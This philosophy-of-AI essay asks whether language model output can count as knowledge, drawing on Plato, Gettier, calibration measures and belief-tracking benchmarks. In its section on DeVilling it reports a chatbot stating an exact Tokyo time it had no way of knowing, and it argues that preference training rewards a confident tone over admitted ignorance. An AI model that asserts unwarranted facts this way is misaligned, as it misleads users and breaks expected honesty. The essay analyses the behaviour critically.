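# Opinion and knowledge in the output of language models: can fluent text be separated from warranted belief?

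## Opinion, knowledge and how a language model comes to make a claim

Doxa and episteme are the Greek words for opinion and knowledge. An opinion may be true, and a person may be completely confident in it, but they lack a sufficient reason for it. Knowledge is a true claim that someone holds for a sufficient reason. Plato used the distinction, among other things, to separate experts from speakers who are merely persuasive. Philosophers have worked on it ever since in epistemology, the study of knowledge.

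The distinction between opinion and knowledge has a new use with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. These models produce true and false sentences in the same well-formed prose. A claim's fluency, meaning how smooth and easy to read it is, is separate from its warrant, meaning whatever makes it reasonable to accept, such as evidence, a reliable process or a proof.

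### Plato's two guides

The simplest case comes from Plato's *Meno* (1924, in W.R.M. Lamb's translation). Socrates imagines two guides on the road to Larissa, one who knows the way and one who has never been there but has a right opinion about it. Both bring their followers to Larissa, and Socrates says the second is just as good a guide as long as his opinion stays right. Meno objects that the man with knowledge will always find the way, while the man with opinion will only sometimes find it. Socrates replies that someone who always has the right opinion is always right. Meno then wonders why anybody prizes knowledge more than right opinion.

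The answer compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, the legendary sculptor whose figures could move. A loose statue is worth little because it runs away. True opinions do good while they stay, but they leave the mind unless someone "makes them fast with causal reasoning". A translation in Haslanger's *Text Analysis Presentation*, a handout for a philosophy course, has "an account of the reason why" instead, which makes it clearer that a person ties down a true opinion, and so comes to know it, by grasping why it is true.

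On a single trip, someone following the two guides could not tell them apart. The difference should show when they are challenged, for example when a confident stranger recommends another road. But holding firm does not prove that a guide has knowledge, because a stubborn man can keep a false opinion for life. Socrates then mentions soothsayers, who say many true things while knowing nothing of what they say, and he groups successful statesmen such as Themistocles with them. Because these statesmen could not make others like themselves, he infers that they had nothing to teach and had governed by good opinion.

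Book V of Plato's *Republic* (1930, in Paul Shorey's translation) draws a sharper distinction. Socrates treats opinion (doxa) and knowledge (episteme) as two faculties, comparable to sight and hearing. He distinguishes faculties by their objects and by what they accomplish. Because knowledge is infallible and opinion is not, he and his companion Glaucon agree that they are different faculties with different objects. Knowledge concerns what fully is, the unchanging Forms such as beauty itself, while opinion concerns things between being and not being, such as the many beautiful things, each of which will also look ugly in some respect. People who attend only to such things have opinions about everything but know none of it.

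Taken literally, this would mean that nobody could know the road to Larissa, which belongs to the changeable world. Jessica Moss, a scholar of ancient philosophy, defends the literal reading in *Plato's Epistemology* (2021). In a review of the book, Szaif thinks there is something fundamentally right in that reading but raises several difficulties. Socrates claims to have only opinion about the Form of the good, which would be impossible if opinion could not reach the Forms. The same thing can also be both seen and touched, so two faculties with different proper objects may still apply to one thing. Szaif suggests that the difference between opinion and knowledge lies in the quality of the mind's contact with its object. The *Meno* offers a more usable version of the distinction for judging what a language model writes, because the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia has to be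 able to count as opinion in one case and as knowledge in another.

### True opinion with an account

In Plato's *Theaetetus* (1921, in Harold North Fowler's translation), Socrates asks what knowledge is and uses the law courts to argue that it is more than true opinion. Orators have only the time the water-clock allows to persuade judges about a robbery that only an eyewitness could know about. If the judges reach the correct verdict, they have a true opinion without knowledge.

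The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* points out that the judges' failure seems to be explained in two incompatible ways: they had too little time, or their judgement was second-hand. The choice matters for a system that learns mostly from text. If second-hand evidence can never give knowledge, a language model has no knowledge of the robbery, but neither does anyone who read about it in a newspaper. If the trouble was haste, then hearsay might give knowledge when it has been checked enough.

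Theaetetus, a young mathematician, next recalls a proposal he once heard, that knowledge is true opinion with an account (logos). Socrates tries out what "an account" could mean, and each attempt fails:

- It could mean putting the opinion into words. But anyone who can speak can do that much.
- It could mean going through the thing's elements in order. Yet Plato describes a learner who spells "Theaetetus" correctly, letter by letter, and then begins "Theodorus" with T where it needs TH. Socrates and Theaetetus agree that such a person does not know even the syllable he got right.
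- It could mean stating the mark that distinguishes the thing from everything else, as the sun is the brightest of the heavenly bodies. But a person needs a right opinion about that mark to have an opinion about this particular thing at all, so the account adds nothing. If he must know the mark, the definition contains the word it was meant to define.

The conversation ends without a definition, but the versions of an "account" that the speakers reject do not include the one from the *Meno*, an explanation of why the opinion is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes this omission as a sign that Plato was not giving up his own view.

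The spelling case applies almost unchanged to language models. A correct answer, even with correct steps, is weak evidence of knowledge until someone has tested the model on closely related questions.

Translators often render doxa as "belief", which can mislead. In modern philosophy, belief is the general attitude of taking something to be true, so whoever knows a thing also believes it. Moss and Schwab (2019), in *The Birth of Belief*, argue that doxa is closer to mere opinion, which a person leaves behind on gaining knowledge. Part of their evidence is that Plato and Aristotle ask whether opinion and knowledge can have the same objects, which would be a very odd question to ask about belief. Aristotle also states that nobody can have doxa and knowledge of the same thing at the same time, and he uses a different word, hupolêpsis, for the general attitude. Moss and Schwab allow that the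 *Meno* is unclear on the point and that Plato may be moving towards the general notion in the *Theaetetus*. They also think "understanding" is a better translation of episteme than "knowledge". Someone can therefore call a model's claim doxa, in the sense of a claim without a securing reason, and leave open whether the model believes anything.

### Justification, luck and reliability

The best-known modern descendant of Theaetetus's proposal is the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, on which a person knows that P if and only if P is true, she believes that P, and she is justified in believing it. Philosophers often call this the traditional analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, revised January 2026) calls this tradition something of a convenient fiction, since the people who did most to spell the analysis out were its attackers.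 The third condition is meant to exclude luck. If William believes for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, he had a true belief but did not know that it would.

Defining knowledge as justified true belief does not exclude all luck. In Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. The president of the company told him about the job, and he counted the coins himself. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is therefore true and justified. But as Gettier observes, it is true because of the number of coins in Smith's own pocket, which he does not know. Almost all epistemologists now accept that such cases refute this definition. The idea is much older.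 Around 770 the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a thirsty traveller who takes a mirage for water and then happens to find real water under a rock at the same spot.

An examiner who marks answers only as right or wrong would give Smith full marks. Most tests of language models are marked the same way, so a model could score highly even if a fair number of its answers were right by the kind of luck Smith had.

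Philosophers also disagree about what makes a belief justified, and this dispute bears directly on machines. Evidentialists, among them Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, hold that a belief is justified when belief is the attitude that best fits the person's evidence. Conee and Feldman count only what is internal to the person's mind as evidence. Process reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce mostly true beliefs, whether or not the person can describe that process.

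A language model might name the right capital for 98 of every 100 countries and cite nothing. A reliabilist can say that these answers have warrant because the process that produces them is mostly right. An evidentialist will ask what evidence the model has that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and it is unclear what would count. Another model might cite an excellent source after every claim but misread a third of its sources. The evidentialist at least has something to assess, while the reliabilist sees a poor process. Both theories are about what people believe, so applying either to a program assumes that its output can stand in for a belief. The dispute over whether language models know anything puts that assumption in question.

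Two smaller points from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the analysis of knowledge also apply to language models. First, a belief can be justified even if nobody has defended it. Most people know that five plus five is ten but would struggle to argue for it, so a model's failure to explain an answer does not by itself show that the answer lacks warrant. Second, a person can have good evidence for a belief but hold it for a different reason. In the entry's example, Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous and comes to believe it is dangerous because a black cat crossed the street. Whenever a chatbot prints a reference next to a claim, we can similarly ask whether it drew the claim from the reference or added the reference afterwards.

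### From probabilities to sentences

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything so far (the user's question and whatever part of the reply already exists), the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

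The program then selects a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | question) = P(*x*₁ | question) × P(*x*₂ | question, *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | question, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁).

The scores depend on the model's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that developers set in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make each actual next token in an enormous collection of text more probable. More exactly, it reduces the sum of −log P(actual next token) over the whole collection. The sum doesn't measure truth, so if a web page contains a mistake, the adjustment makes the mistake more probable. Still, to predict well what follows "The capital of Australia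 is", the model must give "Canberra" a high probability, because people who write such sentences mostly get them right. Pretraining therefore gives the model a great deal of accurate information from what people have written, especially on subjects that many writers have covered and most of them got right.

In the next stage, people compare pairs of replies and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each reply a score *r*. The scores are fitted so that the probability of a rater preferring reply *a* to reply *b* is about 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))). Developers then adjust the language model towards replies with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. This rewards whatever raters like, which includes correct answers when they can recognise them and may also include a confident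 tone. Many developers add training on mathematics and programming problems where software can check the result. This ties the reward to correctness, but often only that of the final answer, so flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer receives the same reward as sound reasoning. The usual ways of scoring answers also favour guessing over leaving a blank, for reasons that learning theory can make exact.

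Before it replies, a model may write out intermediate reasoning or search the web. The resulting text joins the context and changes the probabilities of what comes next. The model still produces its reply by the same mechanism, but the documents it finds can supply evidence that its parameters do not hold. Ingrid's question about what the claim rests on then applies to those documents.

### The probability of a wording and the probability of a claim

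Token probabilities measure how likely a model is to produce a particular wording, so they can't be read directly as its estimate that a claim is true. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives probability 0.5 to the reply "Canberra", 0.3 to "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and 0.1 to "It's Canberra", with the remaining 0.1 spread over replies that name other cities. No single wording has a probability above 0.5, but nine replies in ten will make the same claim. Longer sentences also tend to have lower probabilities, whether or not they are true. A sentence of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

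Researchers can correct for this by sampling many replies, grouping them by meaning and adding up each group. In the example, that gives 0.9 for Canberra. This figure measures how often the model makes the claim, not how likely the claim is to be true. If the user first asks for a story in which Melbourne never stopped being the seat of government, the probability shifts to Melbourne, although Australia's capital is still Canberra. Similarly, "space" is a likely continuation of "The Great Wall of China is visible from" because so many people have written that sentence, whether or not it is true.

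These numbers may still be informative. Where training text is mostly accurate, a claim that the model makes in nearly every sample could well be right more often than one that it makes in a third of them. Internal confidence is certainty that researchers estimate from probabilities, repeated samples or the network's internal activity. Stated confidence is the certainty expressed in the reply, as a number or in words such as "probably". The two can differ because ordinary text generation has no step that reads the probability of the answer and copies it into the sentence. When a model writes "I am 90 per cent sure", the program selects the "90" as it does any other token, based on its probability in that context. Training may bring the stated number into line with the model's accuracy, but researchers have to measure whether it does.

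People show a version of the same split. The philosopher Colin Radford described a man called Albert who takes a quiz on English history and believes he is guessing, yet answers most of the questions correctly, including the year of Queen Elizabeth's death. Radford held that Albert knows the date because he once learned it and never forgot it. Others say Albert is too unsure to know it. If Radford is right, people can know something while expressing little confidence in it, so expressed doubt is no more direct a measure of warrant than expressed certainty.

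### Calibration, and why it is not warrant

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the fraction of its answers that are correct equals that confidence. For example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct.

The common measure of failure is expected calibration error. A researcher sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

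ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m* and *n* the total. If a model gives ten answers at 90 per cent and six are right, there is one bin, and the error is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3. Add ten answers at 60 per cent, again with six right. The new bin has no gap, and the error over all twenty falls to 0.15.

Those twenty answers also show that the measure leaves out discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model was right equally often at 90 per cent confidence and at 60 per cent, so its confidence did not help in finding the mistakes. Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. The twenty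 answers score exactly 50 per cent, which is no better than chance.

The two properties vary independently. The table gives invented figures for four models, each of which answers 100 questions and gets 70 right.

| Confidence on the 70 right answers | Confidence on the 30 wrong answers | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.20 | 50% |
| 95% | 85% | 0.29 | 100% |
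| 100% | 0% | 0 | 100% |

The model with the worst calibration error, at 0.29, is much more useful than the model in the top row. A user who notices that all its answers at 90 per cent confidence or above are true can discard the rest. The top-row model gives every answer 70 per cent confidence and is right 70 per cent of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help separate true claims from false ones. It resembles a weather forecaster who works in a city where it rains on 30 days in every 100 and announces a 30 per cent chance of rain each morning without looking out of the window. Her forecasts will be well calibrated, but she has no more reason to expect rain on one day than on another.

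Such calibration is also easy to manufacture. A developer can test a model on a thousand questions, find that it gets 70 per cent right, and have the software print "70 per cent" after every later answer. If the later questions resemble the test questions, the calibration error will be close to zero, even though the support for each answer has not changed.

A reliabilist might reply that the model in the bottom row is different, and this seems correct. When high confidence goes with true answers and low confidence with false ones, the high-confidence answers come from a process that is mostly right, as reliabilism requires. An evidentialist would still ask what the confidence is based on. Perhaps a model is more confident about large countries because its training text discusses them more. A country's size could then predict accuracy very well, but it is no reason to think that one city rather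 than another is the capital.

The track record can, however, give a reader evidence. Someone who knows that a model's 70 per cent answers have been right 70 per cent of the time has a decent reason to bet on the next one at those odds. That reason belongs to the reader, and it depends heavily on which group of answers the next one is counted in. Suppose that half of the questions behind the 70 per cent were about chemistry, where the model was always right, and half about history, where it was right 40 per cent of the time. If a reader asks only about history, 40 per cent of the answers marked 70 per cent will be right, a gap of 0.3, although the calibration error over the full set is zero. Reliabilists face the same difficulty when they have to say which process produced a belief, and their critics call it the generality problem. In this example, "answering questions" is a fairly reliable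 process, but "answering history questions" is not.

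## Does a language model know that the Earth is round?

Current chatbots answer correctly that the Earth is round. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) ask whether a correct answer is enough to say that a model such as GPT-4 knows this. Computer scientists often count a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But a model that completes this with "Berlin" may complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". Fierro and colleagues therefore took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy, restated each for language models and suggested how to test it. They tried some of the tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, using the claim that platypuses are mammals.

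### Five definitions

Four of the definitions require belief, which Fierro and colleagues define as high confidence in a claim compared with its alternatives. On this definition, a model believes that the Earth is round if it is much more confident in "round" than in "flat".

The philosopher Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is simply true belief. He does not count a lucky guess as a belief, because a belief has to belong to a system of other beliefs. So for a model to know a claim, Fierro and colleagues also require it to believe everything that follows from the claim and nothing that implies the claim is false. To know that the Earth is round, for example, it would have to be confident that a ship's hull disappears over the horizon before its mast does. Read strictly, the definition is impossible to satisfy, because every truth of logic follows from any statement, including "the Earth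 is round", and no person or program believes every truth of logic. In practice, a researcher would have to test a large sample of consequences.

Llama-3 failed this test on platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals. Failing the model for this seems harsh, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is a generalisation with exceptions, like "birds fly". When the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model wrote that platypuses belong to a group of mammals that lay eggs. Most people would fail a similar test on the Earth. They would agree that a round object is equally wide in every direction, and many would agree that the Earth is slightly wider at the equator than from pole to pole.

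Under the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, Fierro and colleagues require the model's answer to be "partially interpretable", meaning that a researcher can trace it to training text that clearly states the claim, or to correct reasoning that derives the claim from things already established. A model could meet this condition by explaining that the Earth casts a round shadow on the Moon during every lunar eclipse. Llama-3 met it for a claim about platypuses because the steps of its explanation were correct. However, an answer can be interpretable without being justified. A researcher who traced "the Earth is round" to a science-fiction story would know where the answer came from but would have found no good reason to believe it. A model may also give a correct explanation that played no part in producing its answer, as with Ingrid and the black cat.

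Linda Zagzebski's definition is stricter about where a belief comes from. She defines knowledge as true belief that arises from intellectual virtue, the care for the truth that good inquirers show. Fierro and colleagues translate this as a true belief whose cause is "motivated only by truthfulness". To test for it, they suggest tracing the answer to training text and then checking whether the model distinguishes reliable from unreliable text, using a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the network's internal activity. In the Earth case, the answer would have to come from sources like astronomy textbooks, and the model would have to distinguish these from posts by people who think the Earth is flat. Probably no chatbot meets the condition as written, because developers also train chatbots to produce replies that raters like. Many schoolchildren would not meet it either,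 if they learned the shape of the Earth partly to pass a test.

Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as basic and explains belief in terms of it. Fierro and colleagues adapt this to language models by counting a model as knowing a claim when the claim is in its "knowledge bank". If the bank is the whole model, then the model knows whatever it outputs, including "the Earth is flat" in a fantasy story. This departs from Williamson's view that only truths can be known. A more interesting version would require a separate component that stores what the model knows and that researchers could read. Fierro and colleagues were not aware of anyone who had found such a component in an ordinary language model, and they recommend using other definitions.

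The last definition, from J. L. Austin, is that knowledge is belief that lets a person go on to say correct and relevant things. The model must believe the claim and be likely to get right the relevant claims that follow from it. One version sets the threshold for this likelihood at 95 per cent. A tester could ask the model why it is night in Tokyo when it is noon in New York, or why the shortest flight between two cities looks curved on a flat map. Llama-3 passes on platypuses under this definition, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is true most of the time. The test resembles Socrates's treatment of the learner who spelled "Theaetetus" correctly and then misspelled "Theodorus". It is the easiest of the five to carry out, and a strong current model would probably pass it for the shape of the Earth.

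### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, recruited through mailing lists, research groups and their own contacts. About half called themselves philosophers and 36 per cent computer scientists. Respondents read an imaginary case in which a scientist establishes, by forensic and DNA analysis, that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. They then rated statements based on the five definitions from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). In the table, ratings of 1 or 2 count as disagreement and ratings of 4 or 5 as agreement.

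| Knowledge is… | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| true belief | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| justified true belief | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| true belief from intellectual virtue | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| basic, and not definable through belief | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| belief that helps with correct predictions | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |

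The definition based on intellectual virtue was the most popular with philosophers and tied for first among computer scientists, although Fierro and colleagues say it is an open question how to test it in a model. Philosophers mostly rejected the predictive definition, which is much closer to how researchers test models. The wording of the statements may explain some of these results. The statement about prediction used the word "useful", which could have suggested that all knowledge must serve some practical goal. The statement about true belief left out the requirement that beliefs fit together, so respondents were not judging Sartwell's full view.

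When asked directly about language models in the survey, only 11 per cent of philosophers said that models have knowledge now, and 54 per cent said they do not. Computer scientists were split, with 34 per cent saying yes and 31 per cent no. More people in both groups, 24 per cent of philosophers and 55 per cent of computer scientists, accepted that a model could have knowledge in theory. Few respondents said that only humans can know things, but that question would also cover animals.

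Fierro and colleagues suggest that the two groups disagree about models because they favour slightly different definitions. This can only partly explain the disagreement, since both groups leaned towards definitions based on justification and virtue. They probably also disagree about what a language model is, including whether it believes anything or cares about the truth. The respondents were around 50 philosophers and 40 computer scientists, all volunteers, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

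### Output without concern for truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that what ChatGPT writes is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter cares only about the impression he makes, not whether what he says is true. If they are right, even a true statement such as "the Earth is round" is bullshit when ChatGPT writes it, because the charge concerns how the statement comes about.

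DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, proposes a mechanism for the argument. The raters whose preferences shape a chatbot's training tend to favour helpful, complete and polished replies over admissions of ignorance. In one of his examples, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo, and the model gave an exact time. When the user challenged it, the model replied that it had no access to real-time data. DeVilling concludes that such training optimises the impression of reliability, and he describes the result as bullshit without a bullshitter.

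This seems to explain the Tokyo reply well, but it is too strong as a claim about everything a model writes. DeVilling says truth "carries no gradient" in the reward, meaning that nothing in the reward pushes the model towards true answers. But raters and software checks reward many correct answers, and the facts also shape the pretraining text. If the Earth were flat, people would have written different books and the model would have given a different answer.

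Instruments also pose a problem for the bullshit thesis. A thermometer does not care about the truth, but its readings are not bullshit, because the temperature determines them. A defender can reply that a chatbot, unlike a thermometer, imitates a sincere speaker. That is a fair point about the chatbot's tone, but it does not show how closely the facts constrain what the chatbot writes. Researchers can measure this constraint, which varies by subject.

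### Judging the sentence and not the speaker

DeVilling also proposes, independently of the charge of bullshit, that we can judge models' outputs as knowledge claims because users take them that way. He thinks we can do this even though models lack beliefs and intentions. When a model with no access to shipping data writes that a package should arrive within three to five business days, we can see that the claim is unwarranted without deciding what the model believes. Similarly, we would criticise a railway company for printing departure times that nobody had checked.

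On this view, a model's wording matters as well as its internal confidence. DeVilling imagines a model that has 70 per cent confidence in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if it writes every answer as "The answer is X", with no sign of doubt, it will mislead its readers 15 times. Good calibration therefore does not justify what a model writes unless its confidence reaches the reader in some form.

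Critics can object that asserting a claim means taking responsibility for it, which a program cannot do. The timetable example suggests an answer, because there the responsibility falls on the company. DeVilling also wants the force of a claim to match the evidence "the system possesses", which raises a harder problem. This standard is easy to apply to a package, where the model either has the tracking data or does not. For the roundness of the Earth, it faces the same difficulty that evidentialism has with Canberra, so the functional view still needs a theory of warrant to determine how much support a claim has.

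### Whether models have beliefs

The best case for ascribing beliefs to models is that a state counts as a belief if it plays the right role, whatever the system is made of. A belief that the Earth is round, for example, makes a system say so, plan a voyage accordingly and reject conflicting claims. *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* uses a simple measure of this kind, treating a model's degree of belief in a statement as the probability it gives to one of the statement's words when that word is hidden. Researchers can then check whether these degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and logic.

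Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, reject the whole approach. They understand belief as thinking something with assent, which only humans and some animals can do. They argue that models lack mental states, so calling their output knowledge in the traditional sense is a category mistake. This conclusion follows if belief has to be a mental state of that kind, but someone who defines belief by its role will not accept that premise. They also acknowledge that reliabilism could allow for knowledge in animals and machines, but set such theories aside to concentrate on justified true belief. Their argument therefore does not rule out that models have knowledge in the reliabilist sense.

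A better reply is to accept the functional test but argue that models fail it. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* reviews earlier studies and reports that language models' judgements depend heavily on context, are easily swayed by irrelevant text placed before the question and tend to contradict one another. If a model answers "round" to one wording and "flat" to another, it is hard to say which it believes. But people are also inconsistent, and nobody concludes that they believe nothing. The studies also concern older models. Still, the reply shows that a single high probability is not enough, so a researcher should vary the wording and see whether the answer stays the same.

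Another test is to contradict the model and see whether its answer changes. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes prompts that put a false claim before a question. In one, the claim is that George Auriol worked in London, when the model usually answers Paris. Other prompts attribute a false claim to the *Encyclopedia Britannica* or to an anonymous Reddit post. A system with something like beliefs should change its answer more readily when the source is the encyclopedia. A model that gave up the round Earth as soon as any user called it flat would not know that the Earth is round, and neither would one that kept its answer whatever the evidence.

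### Learning from something that believes nothing

Even if models have no beliefs, their readers may gain knowledge from them. People learn the temperature from a thermometer, which has no beliefs, because it is reliable. Similarly, a person who has never studied the shape of the Earth could learn that it is round from a chatbot that is nearly always right about such things.

Much depends on what makes it reasonable to accept what others tell us. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026), a master's thesis in philosophy, reviews the main theories of testimony. Reductionists say that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. Anti-reductionists do not require such reasons, so they can allow a person to believe a stranger about a closed road if nothing suggests that the stranger is unreliable. DuVall concludes that a model can count as a credible expert under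 limited conditions, but that it cannot count as a credible ordinary testifier on any of the theories he considers, so a belief based only on its output is not justified.

For some versions of reductionism, this seems right. Elizabeth Fricker thinks the hearer should judge whether the speaker is sincere and competent, and it is hard to see how a program could be sincere. But in David Hume's version, we trust witnesses because we have found that their reports usually match the facts. Someone could find the same about a chatbot's answers to school geography questions without assuming that it is sincere.

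The thermometer comparison has another weakness. A thermometer measures one quantity, and its maker can state the range over which it works. A chatbot answers questions about geography, the location of a user's package and the time in Tokyo in the same tone, and its accuracy on one subject is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, as with the chemistry and history questions earlier. Readers can easily check what a chatbot says about the shape of the Earth, or find out how accurate it has been on similar questions, so few of them depend on it for that. They depend on it most when they can't check the answer and don't know how accurate it has been on the subject.

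### Telling belief from knowledge

Language models also have to distinguish what their users know from what they believe. A patient who says "I believe I have cancer" is reporting a belief, which may be false. Suzgun, a researcher at Stanford, and his colleagues built a benchmark called KaBLE to test whether models make this distinction. It has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks and uses both true and false statements from ten subject areas. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results, for 15 models, and the journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers 24.

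In one task from Suzgun and colleagues, a user states a belief, such as "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis," and the model must say whether the user believes it, choosing from yes, no and undeterminable. The correct answer is always yes, because the user has just said so. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2 per cent of the time when the belief was true, but 64.4 per cent when it was false. According to the journal version, DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. Choosing at random among the three options would give about 33 per cent, so R1's errors on false beliefs were systematic.

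Models did much better when the false belief was someone else's. In the 2024 results, they averaged 80.7 per cent when told, for example, that James believes something false and then asked whether he believes it, compared with 54.4 per cent for false beliefs stated in the first person.

The models lost marks when they did not acknowledge that the user held the false belief, which could easily have happened because they corrected the user instead. Some of the press coverage described this finding almost backwards. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reports that all the models failed to correct false beliefs, and adds that challenging a patient's false beliefs can be crucial.

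Suzgun and colleagues also conclude that models lack a firm grasp of the fact that "know" is factive. Mary can know that the Earth is round only if it is round, though she could believe it either way. Part of their evidence is that models verified true statements more accurately after "I know that" (92.1 per cent) than without it (85.7 per cent), which suggests that they rely on verbal cues. This is weak evidence about factivity, because a model could get the right answer for a true statement by checking the statement and ignoring the verb. For false statements, the benchmark reasonably set no correct answer to the "I know" questions, since a user who says "I know that the Earth is flat" does not know it. The task therefore cannot distinguish a model that understands the verb from one that ignores it.

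### Misreading the verb or correcting the user

If models treated "Do I believe that the Earth is flat?" as a request to check whether it is flat, they would answer no to false beliefs and yes to true ones. This would explain both R1's score and the better results for James, since he is not in the conversation and the model has no reason to correct him. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested this idea on ten open models, including four from the 2026 Qwen 3.5 family. They replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions and added instructions about fact-checking.

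With most expressions, models did worse on false statements, but with "seriously doubt" they did worse on true ones, getting 54.4 per cent correct against 69.1 per cent for false ones. A user who doubts a true statement is mistaken, just like a user who believes a false one. The models therefore made more errors when the user was wrong, as one would expect if they were correcting people.

The instructions give more direct evidence. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on false statements.

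| User's expression | No instruction | Must check facts | May check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

Telling models not to check facts raised accuracy for every group of expressions, and telling them to check lowered it. Some of the gain may come from clearer wording, since each instruction also mentions "the user's stated belief". This could explain why accuracy rose a little even when models were free to check. But the instruction to check contained the same phrase and still lowered accuracy, so fact-checking seems to cause most of the errors.

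The models' written reasoning also supports this. Nguyen and Salim had another model classify 9,000 samples of it, and compared a separate set of labels with their own. On false statements, the models answered correctly in 25.1 per cent of the samples that mainly checked the facts and in 75.8 per cent of the others. In one case, the user supposed that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B correctly pointed out that it was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, but then wrongly answered that the user did not suppose it.

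The size of the problem varied greatly between models, and newer models did not always do better. With "believe", Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B got 97 and 93 per cent right on false statements without extra instruction. The newer Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B got only 33 per cent, but its score rose to 96 per cent when it was instructed not to fact-check, which shows that it was able to answer the question. Nguyen and Salim tested no closed frontier models, so it is still unclear how the strongest chatbots of 2026 would do on this task.

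Nguyen and Salim's scoring is doubtful for "vaguely remember", which produced the largest gap between true and false statements, 50 percentage points. Many philosophers hold that "remember that", like "know that", is factive, meaning that it applies only to what is true. On this view, nobody can remember that Urban III called the First Crusade, because he did not. A model that answers no may therefore be applying the verb correctly, although they count this as an error.

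Correct answers may also show less than they seem to, because the question repeats the user's own words. A model can answer yes by noticing the repetition, even if the verb were nonsense. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) uses a more demanding design, though only with colours. Its prompts state an object's real colour and the colour a character believes it to be, then ask for one or the other. When the question does not specify which, the models tend to give the real colour. Users usually want answers about reality, but the same tendency may cause errors on KaBLE.

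### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

Another test of the distinction requires more than matching words. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves can be true at once. The usual explanation is that someone who asserts a sentence presents herself as believing it, and the second half denies that belief. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave such sentences to 12 models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models and Claude Haiku 5.5.

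The models mostly judged the sentences as people do, as making less sense than an ordinary sentence and more sense than a plain contradiction. Their judgments also depended on the situation, so they were not just rejecting a familiar string of words. If a pupil reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it, she has asserted only her disbelief, and the oddness disappears. This context raised the models' acceptance of the sentence by an average of 40 percentage points without written reasoning and 53 with it, compared with 15 and 6 points for an ordinary sentence.

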